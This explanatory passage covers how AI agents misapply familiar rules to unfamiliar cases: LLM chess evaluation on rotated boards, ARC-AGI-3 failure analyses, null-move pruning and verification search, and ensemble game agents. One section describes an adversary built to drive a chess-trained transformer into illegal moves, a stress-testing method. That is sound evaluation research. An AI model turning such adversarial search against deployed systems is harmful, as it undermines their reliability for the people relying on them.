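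A low score doesn't prove that a model is relying on the old set-up, because the model could also be guessing. Suppose the swap changes the correct answer for half the openings in a test. A model that ignores the swap gets those wrong and the others right, and scores 50%. A model that guesses also scores about 50%. Scoring the two halves separately distinguishes them. The model that ignores the swap gets 0% on the changed half and 100% on the other, while the guesser gets about 50% on both.

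GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its result is mainly of historical interest.

### The same position turned around

A more recent chess test keeps the rules but changes how the board looks. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to evaluate chess positions, then rotated the boards by 180 degrees and asked again. They wrote the positions in *FEN*, a standard notation that lists the board row by row from Black's side, with capital letters for White's pieces and small letters for Black's. In most games, the small letters therefore come mainly at the beginning and the capitals at the end, and rotating the board reverses this order.

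Turning the board would normally change the game, because pawns move in only one direction. Hu and colleagues therefore used boards without pawns. They played random legal moves, removed every pawn, and kept a pair of boards only if the chess program Stockfish gave both nearly the same score. The models had to give scores in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers counted a pair as consistent if a model's two scores differed by no more than 300, roughly the value of a knight or bishop.

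Every model failed, with matching scores in only 1.6% (DeepSeek Chat) to 10.6% (Grok 4.1 Fast) of the 500 pairs. GPT-5.1 scored both boards without claiming a forced checkmate in 366 pairs, but its scores matched in only 14. When the researchers gave GPT-5.1 other positions, each once in FEN and once in English sentences, its scores matched in 97.4% of pairs, so random variation between answers is unlikely to explain the failure.

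Other models often declined to give a score, which the prompt told them to do if a position was illegal. Of the 3,000 requests about rotated boards, 1,367 ended in a refusal, compared with 355 for the same boards before rotation. In 1,324 of the refusals, the model called the legal board illegal or impossible. The most common reason, given 818 times, was that one side had more than one king, though every board had exactly one king of each colour.

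The table shows how many of the 500 pairs received ordinary scores for both boards, meaning scores too low to indicate a forced checkmate. Mirroring swaps left and right, so White's pieces stay at their usual end. The last column comes from a separate test with 500 illegal positions.

| Model | Mirrored pairs with two ordinary scores | Rotated pairs with two ordinary scores | Illegal positions rejected |
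|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 486 | 366 | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 469 | 32 | 44.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 401 | 48 | 79.2% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 390 | 87 | 74.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 354 | 104 | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 274 | 50 | 96.0% |

Hu and colleagues suggest that the models have adapted to the usual form of FEN, which lists Black's home rows first and White's last. On 444 of the 500 rotated boards, White's king stood on one of the two rows at Black's end. If the models rely on where pieces usually appear in the text, they could misread such a board before they evaluate it. The many nonexistent kings fit this explanation.

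Another test supports this explanation. The researchers flipped boards from top to bottom and exchanged the colours, which kept White's pieces at the usual end. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave ordinary scores to both boards in 459 of these pairs, compared with 48 of the rotated pairs. But the flipped boards had pawns and the rotated ones did not, and boards without pawns are unusual in themselves. A cleaner test would rotate the pawnless boards and exchange their colours. If the models then did much better, the problem would be White's pieces at Black's end rather than the missing pawns.

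A refusal is poor evidence that a model has checked a position against the rules. Grok 4.1 Fast gave scores to 222 of the 500 illegal positions, and it refused to score at least one of the two legal boards in 387 of the rotated pairs.

Refusals can also make a model look better than it is. DeepSeek Chat's two scores differed by an average of 997 centipawns after rotation, compared with 2,531 for GPT-5.1. But DeepSeek's average comes from only 32 pairs and leaves out everything it refused or scored as a forced checkmate. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the result of every request alongside such averages.

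One of their tests is closer to the situation at the tenth mint. It uses pairs of positions that are one legal move apart and have almost identical descriptions, but whose Stockfish scores differ by at least 80 centipawns. GPT-5.1 did best, yet the size of the change in its score was off by an average of 298 centipawns. A model that treats similar-looking positions as alike would change its score too little. The published average doesn't show whether this happened, because it treats changes that are too large and too small the same way.

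All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and five of them answered without first writing out any reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash did reason and also failed on the rotated boards, but comparing it with the other models can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Even Stockfish scores equivalent boards differently after a shallow search. Hu and colleagues cite work in which deeper searches made it much more consistent, so a language model given more time might also improve, though they did not test this.

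### Searching for moves that make a chess model err

Outsiders can't easily trace a commercial language model's mistakes to its training text because they don't know exactly what that text contained. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoided this problem by training 24 small networks only on lists of chess moves. Each network has 86 million weights and the same basic design as GPT-2, an early language model. It reads moves such as "e2e4" (from e2 to e4) and predicts the next one. It is never given the rules of chess, so it has to infer them from the games.

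The usual measure of these networks is how often they predict a legal move. The best ones, trained on the largest collections of games, did so between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on games like those in their training. If errors were independent, even a network at 99.75% would make forty predictions in a row without an illegal move about 90% of the time.

Balogh and Jelasity then had each network play Black against an adversary that tried to make it choose an illegal move. The adversary itself could play only legal moves. The most effective version chose each of its moves as follows:

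1. List all of White's legal moves.
2. For each one, find the illegal reply to which the network gives the highest probability.
3. Play the move for which that probability is highest.

Each network played 1,000 games, each starting from the first ten moves of a game in its training data. The adversary succeeded in 97.2% of games against a network trained on ten million games of random legal moves. Against a network trained on 16 million games between people on Lichess, it succeeded in about 39%.

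The Lichess network seems to have learned the rules much better. To check this, Balogh and Jelasity started more games with random legal moves, which lead to positions that human players seldom reach. The table shows how often the Lichess network made an illegal move from each kind of start.

| Start of the game | Against random moves | Against the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from a training game | 10.7% | about 39% |
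| 20 random moves | 24.4% | 66.7% |
| 40 random moves | 36.0% | 78.5% |
| 60 random moves | 49.5% | 86.4% |

The further a game starts from normal play, the more often the network breaks the rules. Balogh and Jelasity attribute this to people playing only a small share of the legal moves. A network trained to predict human moves gets no evidence about whether a move that nobody plays is illegal or just bad. CoinRun's training levels left a similar ambiguity because reaching the coin always meant reaching the end. Following the rule "play what people usually play" keeps the network's moves legal as long as the game resembles ones people play.

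Habits from human games can't be the whole explanation, because the network trained on random games had no such habits to carry over and the adversary beat it even more often. Neither network had learned a rule for legal moves that holds on every board. The Lichess network's failures were just harder to detect, because a test that starts from ordinary games seldom reaches the positions that cause them.

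A network may not use the board position to choose its move, even when that position can be read from its internal activity. Balogh and Jelasity trained a probe to read the position of every piece from a network's internal activity, and used a second adversary to try to confuse the probe. When the Lichess network made illegal moves against this adversary, about 81% of them were also illegal on the board that the probe read. For the network trained on ten million random games, the figure was about 86%.

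Some of the failures have little to do with chess. No training game was longer than 150 moves, and many networks suddenly became unreliable in longer games. This was most common in networks trained to predict all the legal moves at once, a method Balogh and Jelasity otherwise consider an improvement. With this training, the Lichess network made an illegal move in 91.4% of games against a random opponent, compared with 10.7% with ordinary training. The length of the games may account for much of the difference, so these totals alone don't show that the training did harm.

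### Games that come without instructions

Chess tests show what a model does with a game it knows, while ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, uses 135 small turn-based games that its designers built by hand to be unfamiliar. The player gets no instructions and has to try the available actions, work out what they do, and infer the goal. The designers also tried to leave out anything that requires cultural knowledge, so experience of other games should help as little as possible.

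Scores depend on how many actions a player uses compared with people who completed the same level, so an agent that wastes moves can lose points even if it wins. At least two people have solved each game without special training, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra under the standard conditions. The same model scored 99.9% with a different *harness*, the software that passes information between a model and the game. OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, but the results listed in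 IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) are for tasks such as legal work, financial analysis and coding.

The early scores show that language models were very bad at these games, but not why. A model could fail because it treats a new game as a familiar one, can't remember what it has tried, or never works out the goal. To find the cause, a researcher has to look at what the model did and, if possible, the reasoning it wrote down.

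### Mistaking a new game for a known one

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 game recordings and reasoning records from two models from the spring, GPT-5.5 (which had scored 0.43%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.18%). The foundation's staff wrote a correct strategy for each game and used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with it. People then checked the findings by hand.

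In one of the three common failures, the models mistook an unfamiliar game for a known one. They explained new mechanics as those of Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong, CoinRun and other games. According to ARC Prize, the model built a theory of the whole game from a partial visual resemblance, then wasted actions testing that theory.

The game ls20 requires the player to combine keys, but GPT-5.5 interpreted it as Breakout, the arcade game in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes the model's reasoning: "it could be more like 'Breakout,' with bricks at the top and a paddle". GPT-5.5 scored zero on ls20. In another game, cd82, it settled on theories about falling sand and Flood-It, a puzzle in which the player fills a board with colour.

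"If it looks like Breakout, play it like Breakout" is a sensible rule for most games that people write about or ask a model to play. With it, the model doesn't have to discover what a paddle does. The rule fails every time in games built to be unfamiliar. The benchmark designer therefore chooses how often the model meets an exception, much as an opponent in Go can choose how often KataGo has to judge a loop.

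The quoted sentence alone isn't enough to establish The Decoder's claim that the Breakout assumption ruined any chance of progress in ls20. The sentence only raises a possibility, and considering a wrong idea does no harm if the model then tests it and drops it. A record of actions that make sense only in Breakout, such as repeatedly lining up a supposed paddle with a supposed ball, would be better evidence.

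GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize ran it again in a mode designed to make it describe its interpretation of the game. The official score doesn't come from those runs. Asking the model what a game appears to be could encourage it to compare the game with ones it knows. ARC Prize doesn't report how many of the 160 records contain this mistake, and it describes a different failure as the most common.

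In that more common failure, a model saw what an action did but didn't work out how to use it. Opus 4.7 also played cd82, in which the player copies a target by turning a bucket and dipping it in paint. By its sixth action it had noticed both the turning and the dipping, but it never combined them, and it scored zero. This failure can be explained without assuming that the model carried over a rule from another game.

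### A rule learned one level earlier

Another failure comes closer to a generality trap, although the model formed the rule within the game. Opus 4.7 solved the first level of ka59 in 37 actions despite wrongly assuming that a click teleports the active character. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but the model kept following a rule that it should click each target to fill it. It never recovered and scored 2.04% on the game.

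A language model that carries its conclusions from one level to the next can fall into the kind of trap that Zafar and colleagues designed, in which a habit learned in early levels backfires in a later one. Early success can make the mistake harder to correct because it looks like proof that the model's rule works.

A model sometimes learns the right rule from a level it wins. In ar25, Opus 4.7 had worked out by its fourth action that movements were mirrored, and it solved the first level. On the second, it discovered that the player can move the axis of the mirror, but only after 227 steps. It then abandoned that rule for other theories, including one about punching holes, and scored 0.15%.

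ARC Prize says the two models differ in *compression*, or turning many observations into a short, usable theory. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 produced more ideas, including correct ones, but had trouble choosing among them. In ar25 it identified the mirror effect, then went back to considering Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. Only Opus 4.7's behavior fits the usual picture of an agent that relies too much on a rule.

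### Memory as a rival explanation

A model that keeps returning to the idea that an unfamiliar game works like Tetris may no longer have access to its reasons for rejecting that idea. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some short notes, but once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the oldest messages disappeared too.

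OpenAI changed both settings for GPT-5.6 Sol, keeping the model's reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model is better than the official score suggests. ARC Prize responded that its standard approach avoids provider-specific settings so that it can compare models fairly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

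The foundation's own test of GPT-6 Astra later found a similar effect. At the maximum reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with one that used OpenAI's features for keeping and summarising the model's earlier work. At the "high" setting, the scores were 54.8% and 99.9%. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% using OpenAI's features.

Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from two different test conditions, so the difference does not show progress over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. Astra's comparable score is 62.7%.

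The comparison also limits how much carried-over rules can explain. Astra has the same weights with both harnesses, and so the same expectations from its training text. If those expectations were enough to make it fail, it should have failed with both. They could still contribute when memory is poor, because a model that has lost its evidence against a familiar theory may propose it again. Neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI reports such a comparison for GPT-5.5, so it is unknown how much memory contributed to its mistakes in ls20.

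A researcher could test the Breakout explanation directly by keeping the rules of ls20 but changing its appearance so that nothing on the screen resembles bricks or a paddle. If GPT-5.5 then did better, the resemblance had been hurting its play. The researcher should run both versions with the harness that keeps the model's reasoning, so that forgetting doesn't hide the effect.

ARC Prize's analysis of Astra focuses on the model's successes and does not break down its remaining failures. With OpenAI's features and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It kept notes on the positions of objects, the effects of controls and the steps of unfinished plans, in a shorthand it made up for each game. In a separate setup that let it write and run programs, Astra built a small simulator for tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols. It added rules for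 combat and patrols as it discovered them, and wrote another program to compare the simulator's predictions with the actual game.

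## How an agent can check a rule before relying on it

Chess programs have long checked one of their own rules, *null-move pruning*, much as Astra checked its simulator against the actual game. The rule saves a lot of searching, and programmers understand its exception well, so it is a clear example of how much work a check takes and what it can miss.

### A rule about passing

A chess program searches a tree of possible moves and can skip a branch once it has established that the opponent would avoid it. Let β (beta) be the score to which the opponent can already hold the player by choosing a different move earlier. If the player can get at least β in the current position, the opponent will avoid that position, so the program doesn't need to calculate how far the player's score there exceeds β.

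Proving that a player can reach a score of at least β normally means searching the player's moves. In null-move pruning, the program tries to prove it with less searching by letting the player pass, which the rules of chess forbid. The program assumes that passing is never better than the best real move, so if the player would still reach β after passing, some real move should reach it too.

David-Tabibi and Netanyahu (2008), in *Verified Null-Move Pruning*, describe what the program does at each position:

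1. Skip the rule if the player is in check or if the previous move was also a pass.
2. Let the player pass, then search the opponent's replies less deeply than usual, asking only whether the player's score reaches β.
3. If it does, discard the branch without trying any real move.
4. If it doesn't, search the real moves as usual.

After a pass, the program searches R fewer moves ahead than it would after a real move. Suppose it has ten moves of search left, counting each side's moves separately. After a real move it would search nine more, but after a pass with R = 3 it searches only six. This reduction provides most of the saving, but it also causes errors unrelated to passing, because a shallower search can miss a threat.

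Programs that prune branches in this way began to beat programs that searched everything, and David-Tabibi and Netanyahu report that such programs had won every World Computer Chess Championship since 1992. In the forum discussion *Null Move Pruning gives worse results* (2023), the programmer Rasmus Althoff compared his chess program with and without the rule over 6,000 fast games. The rule added 54 Elo rating points, which corresponds to scoring about 58% against the version without it.

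### When every move does harm

The rule fails in *zugzwang*, a position in which the player would rather pass because every legal move makes things worse. In this example, k is Black's king, K is White's king and P is a white pawn.

```
    a b c d e
8   . . k . .
7   . . P . .
6   . . . K .
```

If it were White's turn, the game would be a draw. White could move the king to c6, which is stalemate because Black has no legal move, or move it elsewhere and lose the pawn. But it is Black's turn, and Black's only legal move is king to b7. White's king then goes to d7, and the pawn becomes a queen.

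Suppose β is 0, the score for a draw, so the program checks whether Black can at least draw. It lets Black pass, finds the draw within a few moves, and discards the branch as good enough for Black, even though Black is actually lost. Searching more deeply after the pass wouldn't help, because the position with White to move really is a draw.

In chess, zugzwang is rare while many pieces remain and common in endings with only kings and pawns. How well the rule works also depends on the game. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that zugzwang matters more in Othello, where programs either don't use null moves or use them differently. Go players may pass, so zugzwang arises only if a change to the game or program removes that option, as the patch against early passing did in KataGo.

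### Two ways to guard the rule

The simplest guard is to switch the rule off when a side has only a king and pawns. Checking for this takes almost no computation, but in those endings the program loses the computation the rule would have saved.

The guard can miss zugzwangs with more pieces on the board. Chessprogramming wiki's *Null Move Test-Positions* lists five positions in which the rule may fail because of zugzwang. Four contain rooks, queens or other pieces, although trades may remove some of these before the zugzwang arises. In one, each side has a king, a queen and a rook, and White's best move is a quiet king move.

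*Verification search* doesn't need a list of dangerous endings. When a pass reaches β, the program does the following instead of discarding the branch:

1. Reduce the remaining depth by one move and search the real moves.
2. If one of them also reaches β, discard the branch.
3. If none does, restore the full depth and search again.

In the example, passing appears to give Black a draw, but Black's only real move loses, and this contradiction reveals the zugzwang. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu treat every such contradiction as a zugzwang, although the shallow search after the pass may instead have missed a threat. Searching again is the right response in both cases.

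To save computation, their program verifies only the first successful pass in a branch. It accepts later passes in that branch without checking them, so it can still miss a zugzwang deeper down.

They tested the method on tactical puzzles and on positions with a forced checkmate. The table shows the number of positions searched for 138 puzzles at a depth of ten moves and how many problems each version solved.

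| Version | Positions searched | Puzzles solved (of 138) | Mates in four found (of 434) | Mates in five found (of 353) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1 | 11.0 billion | 71 | 433 | 347 |
| R = 2 | 1.9 billion | 66 | 385 | 292 |
| R = 3 | 0.9 billion | 65 | 379 | 286 |
| R = 3 with verification | 1.4 billion | 71 | 431 | 340 |

Verification increased the size of the search at R = 3 by 68%, but the search was still 23% smaller than at R = 2, the usual setting at the time. Verification also cut the number of missed mates in five from 67 to 13. At a depth of nine moves, however, the verified version solved 60 puzzles, while the R = 2 version solved 62. The verified version scored 68.5 points in 100 games against the R = 2 version.

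None of these figures measures how well verification handles zugzwang. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu removed every test position in which a side had only a king and pawns, because they wanted to compare tactical strength. The missed mates therefore mainly reflect the shallower search. Their claim that the method detects most zugzwangs is based on how it works, not on a count. The experiments also used only one program, and the article first appeared in 2002.

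A participant in the forum discussion *What is verification search & what is it for ?* says that verification helps with chess problems but adds little playing strength, because zugzwang is relatively rare. According to GNU's *Null move*, the chess program Fruit keeps the rule on throughout the game with R = 3 and adds a verification search in the endgame. This is a compromise in which the stage of the game, which takes little computation to determine, decides when the program runs the slower check.

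### Simulating the next move

A planning agent in WaferThinMints can check "eat mints" with much less work by simulating only the move onto the mint. This adds one simulated step to a decision, or up to six if the agent compares all its possible actions.

One simulation can be misleading when a game involves chance. If a move is fatal 20% of the time, a single trial misses the danger in 80% of cases, and ten trials still miss it in about 11%. A one-step check also can't detect harm that comes later, such as the waiter cornering a full player. Learning agents can't run this check.

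The agent also has to evaluate the simulated state, and that evaluation may rely on a faulty rule. Anderson, Rodgers and colleagues (2019), in *Ensemble Decision Systems for General Video Game Playing*, report an example from CamelRace, where the player must reach the finish line before the other camels. Their one-step agent, which favours moves that bring it closer to the finish line, won 120 of 150 races. OLETS, a more capable tree search, won only 21 because the game gives no points before the finish to guide its search.

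The 150 races consisted of 30 on each of five levels. Moving closer to the exit works on the first four, but on the fifth the agent gets stuck against a wall. Its 120 wins are consistent with winning every race on the first four levels and none on the fifth. The forward model simulated each step correctly, but the agent scored the steps by how close they brought it to the exit, which fails when a wall is in the way.

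### When a check is worth its cost

An agent with little time can't check everything, so it has to decide which checks are worth making. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of this decision for game-playing programs around 1990. Its central quantity is the *value of computation*:

value of computation = expected value of the action chosen after computing − expected value of the action the agent would choose now − cost of computing.

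The agent should compute if the result is positive. A computation that can't change the agent's action is never worth its cost.

Suppose an agent is standing next to a mint in the 2019 version of WaferThinMints and estimates that the mint is deadly with probability p. As in the earlier example, a check lowers its score by 0.1 points.

Without a check, eating is worth 1 − 21p and walking away is worth 0. A reliable check lets the agent eat safe mints and refuse deadly ones, which is worth 1 − p. As long as the agent would otherwise eat, the value of the check is therefore

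(1 − p) − (1 − 21p) − 0.1 = 20p − 0.1.

This is positive if p is above 0.005, the same break-even point as before. If p is above 1/21, the agent would walk away if it didn't check, and the check is useful because it might show that the mint is safe. The check is then worth 0.9 − p.

The formula is only as good as the agent's estimate of p. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened in n tries, and it gives 1/(n + 2). After nine safe mints in its first game, the agent estimates the risk from the tenth at 1/11. The check is worth about 0.8 points, so the agent makes it and survives.

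Suppose the agent has played many games and never eaten more than nine mints in any of them. After 199 safe mints in total, its estimate falls below 0.005 and it stops checking. The first time it eats a tenth mint in one game, it dies, even though it applied the formula correctly.

The agent could instead keep a separate count for mints eaten with a full bar. It has never done this, so n is 0 and the estimated risk is one half. The check is then worth 0.4 points, however many mints the agent has eaten while hungry. An agent that keeps separate counts based on the right cue will check the first time it meets the exception.

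Programs also tend to estimate the value of each computation separately, which can make them stop too early. In the version with the waiter, simulating twenty more steps might show that the player will end up trapped, but the program may never get that far if simulating just one more step wouldn't change the best move.

### Learning when to think longer

A designer can also train a separate network, a *gate*, to decide when the agent should stop and search. With the same penalties and one exception in 1,000 decisions, never checking loses an average of 0.02 points per decision, while always checking loses 0.1. A gate whose inputs contain no useful cue will therefore learn never to check.

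A gate that can detect the cue doesn't have to be precise, because one missed exception loses as many points as 200 unnecessary checks. If the gate flags 5% of all decisions, including every exception, the checks lose 0.005 points per decision and save 0.02. But training the gate is as difficult as training the agent, because only one case in 1,000 is an exception.

Programmers are still changing how chess programs decide where to search less. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260710-1819* (2026) records a change to Stockfish that makes the reduction after a null move depend on how far the program's evaluation exceeds β. The more favourable the position looks, the less the program searches it. In a test of 85,504 games, the new version won 22,383, lost 22,000 and drew the rest, scoring 50.2% of the points.

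A test like this detects small improvements in ordinary games but, as with KataGo's loops, can't show whether a rare exception has become more dangerous. To measure that risk, a tester would have to run both versions on a collection of zugzwang positions and report those results separately.

Published tests of how a learned gate handles rare, damaging exceptions are hard to find. ARC Prize has results for Astra at different reasoning settings, but the testers chose each setting in advance, so the results don't show whether Astra can tell which decisions need more thought.

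### Asking several methods

An agent can also consult several methods that are likely to make different mistakes. Anderson, Rodgers and colleagues call such an agent an *ensemble decision system*. On every turn, each method proposes an action and gives it a value. A program called the arbitrator then chooses a proposal by highest value, by majority vote, or at random.

GVGAI doesn't let agents run methods in parallel, so two methods each get about half of the 40 milliseconds. In another test, each method got the full time, but the player had to stand still while the methods took turns.

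The most successful ensemble tested combined two copies of OLETS, one that tries to win and score points and another that favours squares the player has seldom visited. In SisterSaviour, the player gets 2 points for shooting a hostage and only 1 for rescuing one, but rescuing all three makes it possible to defeat a scorpion for 14 points and win. The ensemble won 59 of 150 games of SisterSaviour, while OLETS alone won one.

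Anderson repeated the comparison in his thesis with 21 agents and 32 games, eight of them deceptive. The table shows win rates for the best ensemble and some other agents.

| Agent | Eight deceptive games | All 32 games |
|---|---|---|
| Two OLETS searches in parallel, 40 ms each | 79.4% | 61.9% |
| Two OLETS searches sharing 40 ms | 78.3% | 59.1% |
| OLETS alone, 40 ms | 69.8% | 59.8% |
| OLETS alone, 80 ms | 68.5% | 60.5% |
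| YBCriber | 69.4% | 78.5% |
| YoloBot | 66.6% | 74.3% |

Doubling the time for OLETS made almost no difference, while adding a search with a different goal raised its win rate on the deceptive games by more than eight percentage points. This supports the idea that a different method can help when more time for the same search doesn't. But across all games, YBCriber and YoloBot did much better than the ensembles. Anderson says that ensembles took the top three places on the deceptive games, but in his figures adrienctx, listed fourth, won 73.6% and the third-placed ensemble won 73.5%.

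Win rates are also a poor measure of resistance to deception. Every agent won every game of Flower, where the difficulty is waiting until the flowers are worth more points. In DeceptiCoins, a player can win by taking the tempting path. The ensemble that shared 40 milliseconds won about 86% of its DeceptiCoins games and OLETS won 80%, but the ensemble scored only 0.20 and OLETS 0.44 on a scale where 0 is the lowest average score and 1 the highest. Anderson concludes that the trap fooled the ensembles some of the time. Some of their wins on the deceptive games therefore came from falling for the trap.

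Adding a second method can also make an agent worse at a game it already plays well. In the 2019 experiment, OLETS won 96% of its games of Plaqueattack, while the ensemble sharing 40 milliseconds won 30%. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the exploring search gave its proposals such high values that they outweighed the goal of the game.

One of the thesis's ensembles comes closer to a safety check. It pairs an ordinary Monte Carlo tree search with a pessimistic one that looks for the worst outcomes. This raised the win rate in WaferThinMints from 82.4% to 94.4%, but results across the deceptive games as a whole stayed about the same. When Anderson gave the pessimistic search the goal of exploring, the ensemble lost all 250 of its games of WaferThinMints. The benefit of including a method that looks for danger therefore also depends on the goal it is given and how the arbitrator uses its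 proposal.

A veto would use a warning more directly. Anderson and colleagues proposed a "survival voice" that could block losing moves, but they had not built it. Suppose three methods each miss a deadly mint 20% of the time, independently of one another. A majority vote misses it in 10.4% of cases. If any one method can veto the move, the danger gets through only when all three miss it, which happens in 0.8% of cases. But if each method also wrongly vetoes 5% of safe moves, the agent refuses about 14% of them.

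These benefits disappear if the methods make the same mistakes. Several Go programs misjudge loops as KataGo does, so letting them vote would give little protection. The five agents that Bontrager and colleagues trained on Invest differed only in which far corner they waited in. An arbitrator looking for disagreement would have detected that difference and missed their shared mistake.

### Where the warning comes from

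A one-step simulation takes little enough computation that an agent can run it before every risky move. To decide when to run checks that take more computation, the agent needs some sign that the current case may be an exception, and that sign often comes from the same evaluation that may be wrong.

Fruit considers a null move only if its evaluation of the position is at least β, and the 2026 change to Stockfish makes it search least where its evaluation is most favourable. This is reasonable in ordinary positions, where deeper search usually confirms a large lead. But if KataGo had reduced its search whenever its estimated chance of winning was high, it would have searched least in the games it was losing to the loop attack.

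A warning is safer if it doesn't depend on the agent's evaluation of the position. A chess program can detect an ending with only kings and pawns by counting the pieces, but someone has to know beforehand that such endings are dangerous. Counting how often the agent has met a situation requires less prior knowledge. This works for the full bar in WaferThinMints, provided the agent treats a full bar as a new situation and doesn't count all mints together.

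An agent could also check a random 1% of its decisions. At 0.1 points per check, this lowers its score by an average of only 0.001 points per decision. But if one decision in 1,000 is an exception, the checks will find only about one of the 100 exceptions in every 100,000 decisions.

Verification search avoids much of this difficulty because it tests the assumption behind the rule. The program only has to check whether passing scored better than every real move, so it doesn't need to recognise a zugzwang. An agent can likewise simulate a bite of the tenth mint and compare the result with the point the rule predicts. The comparison helps only if the error shows up within the search, and in Go the capture of a loop can be too far ahead for even a very long search to find.
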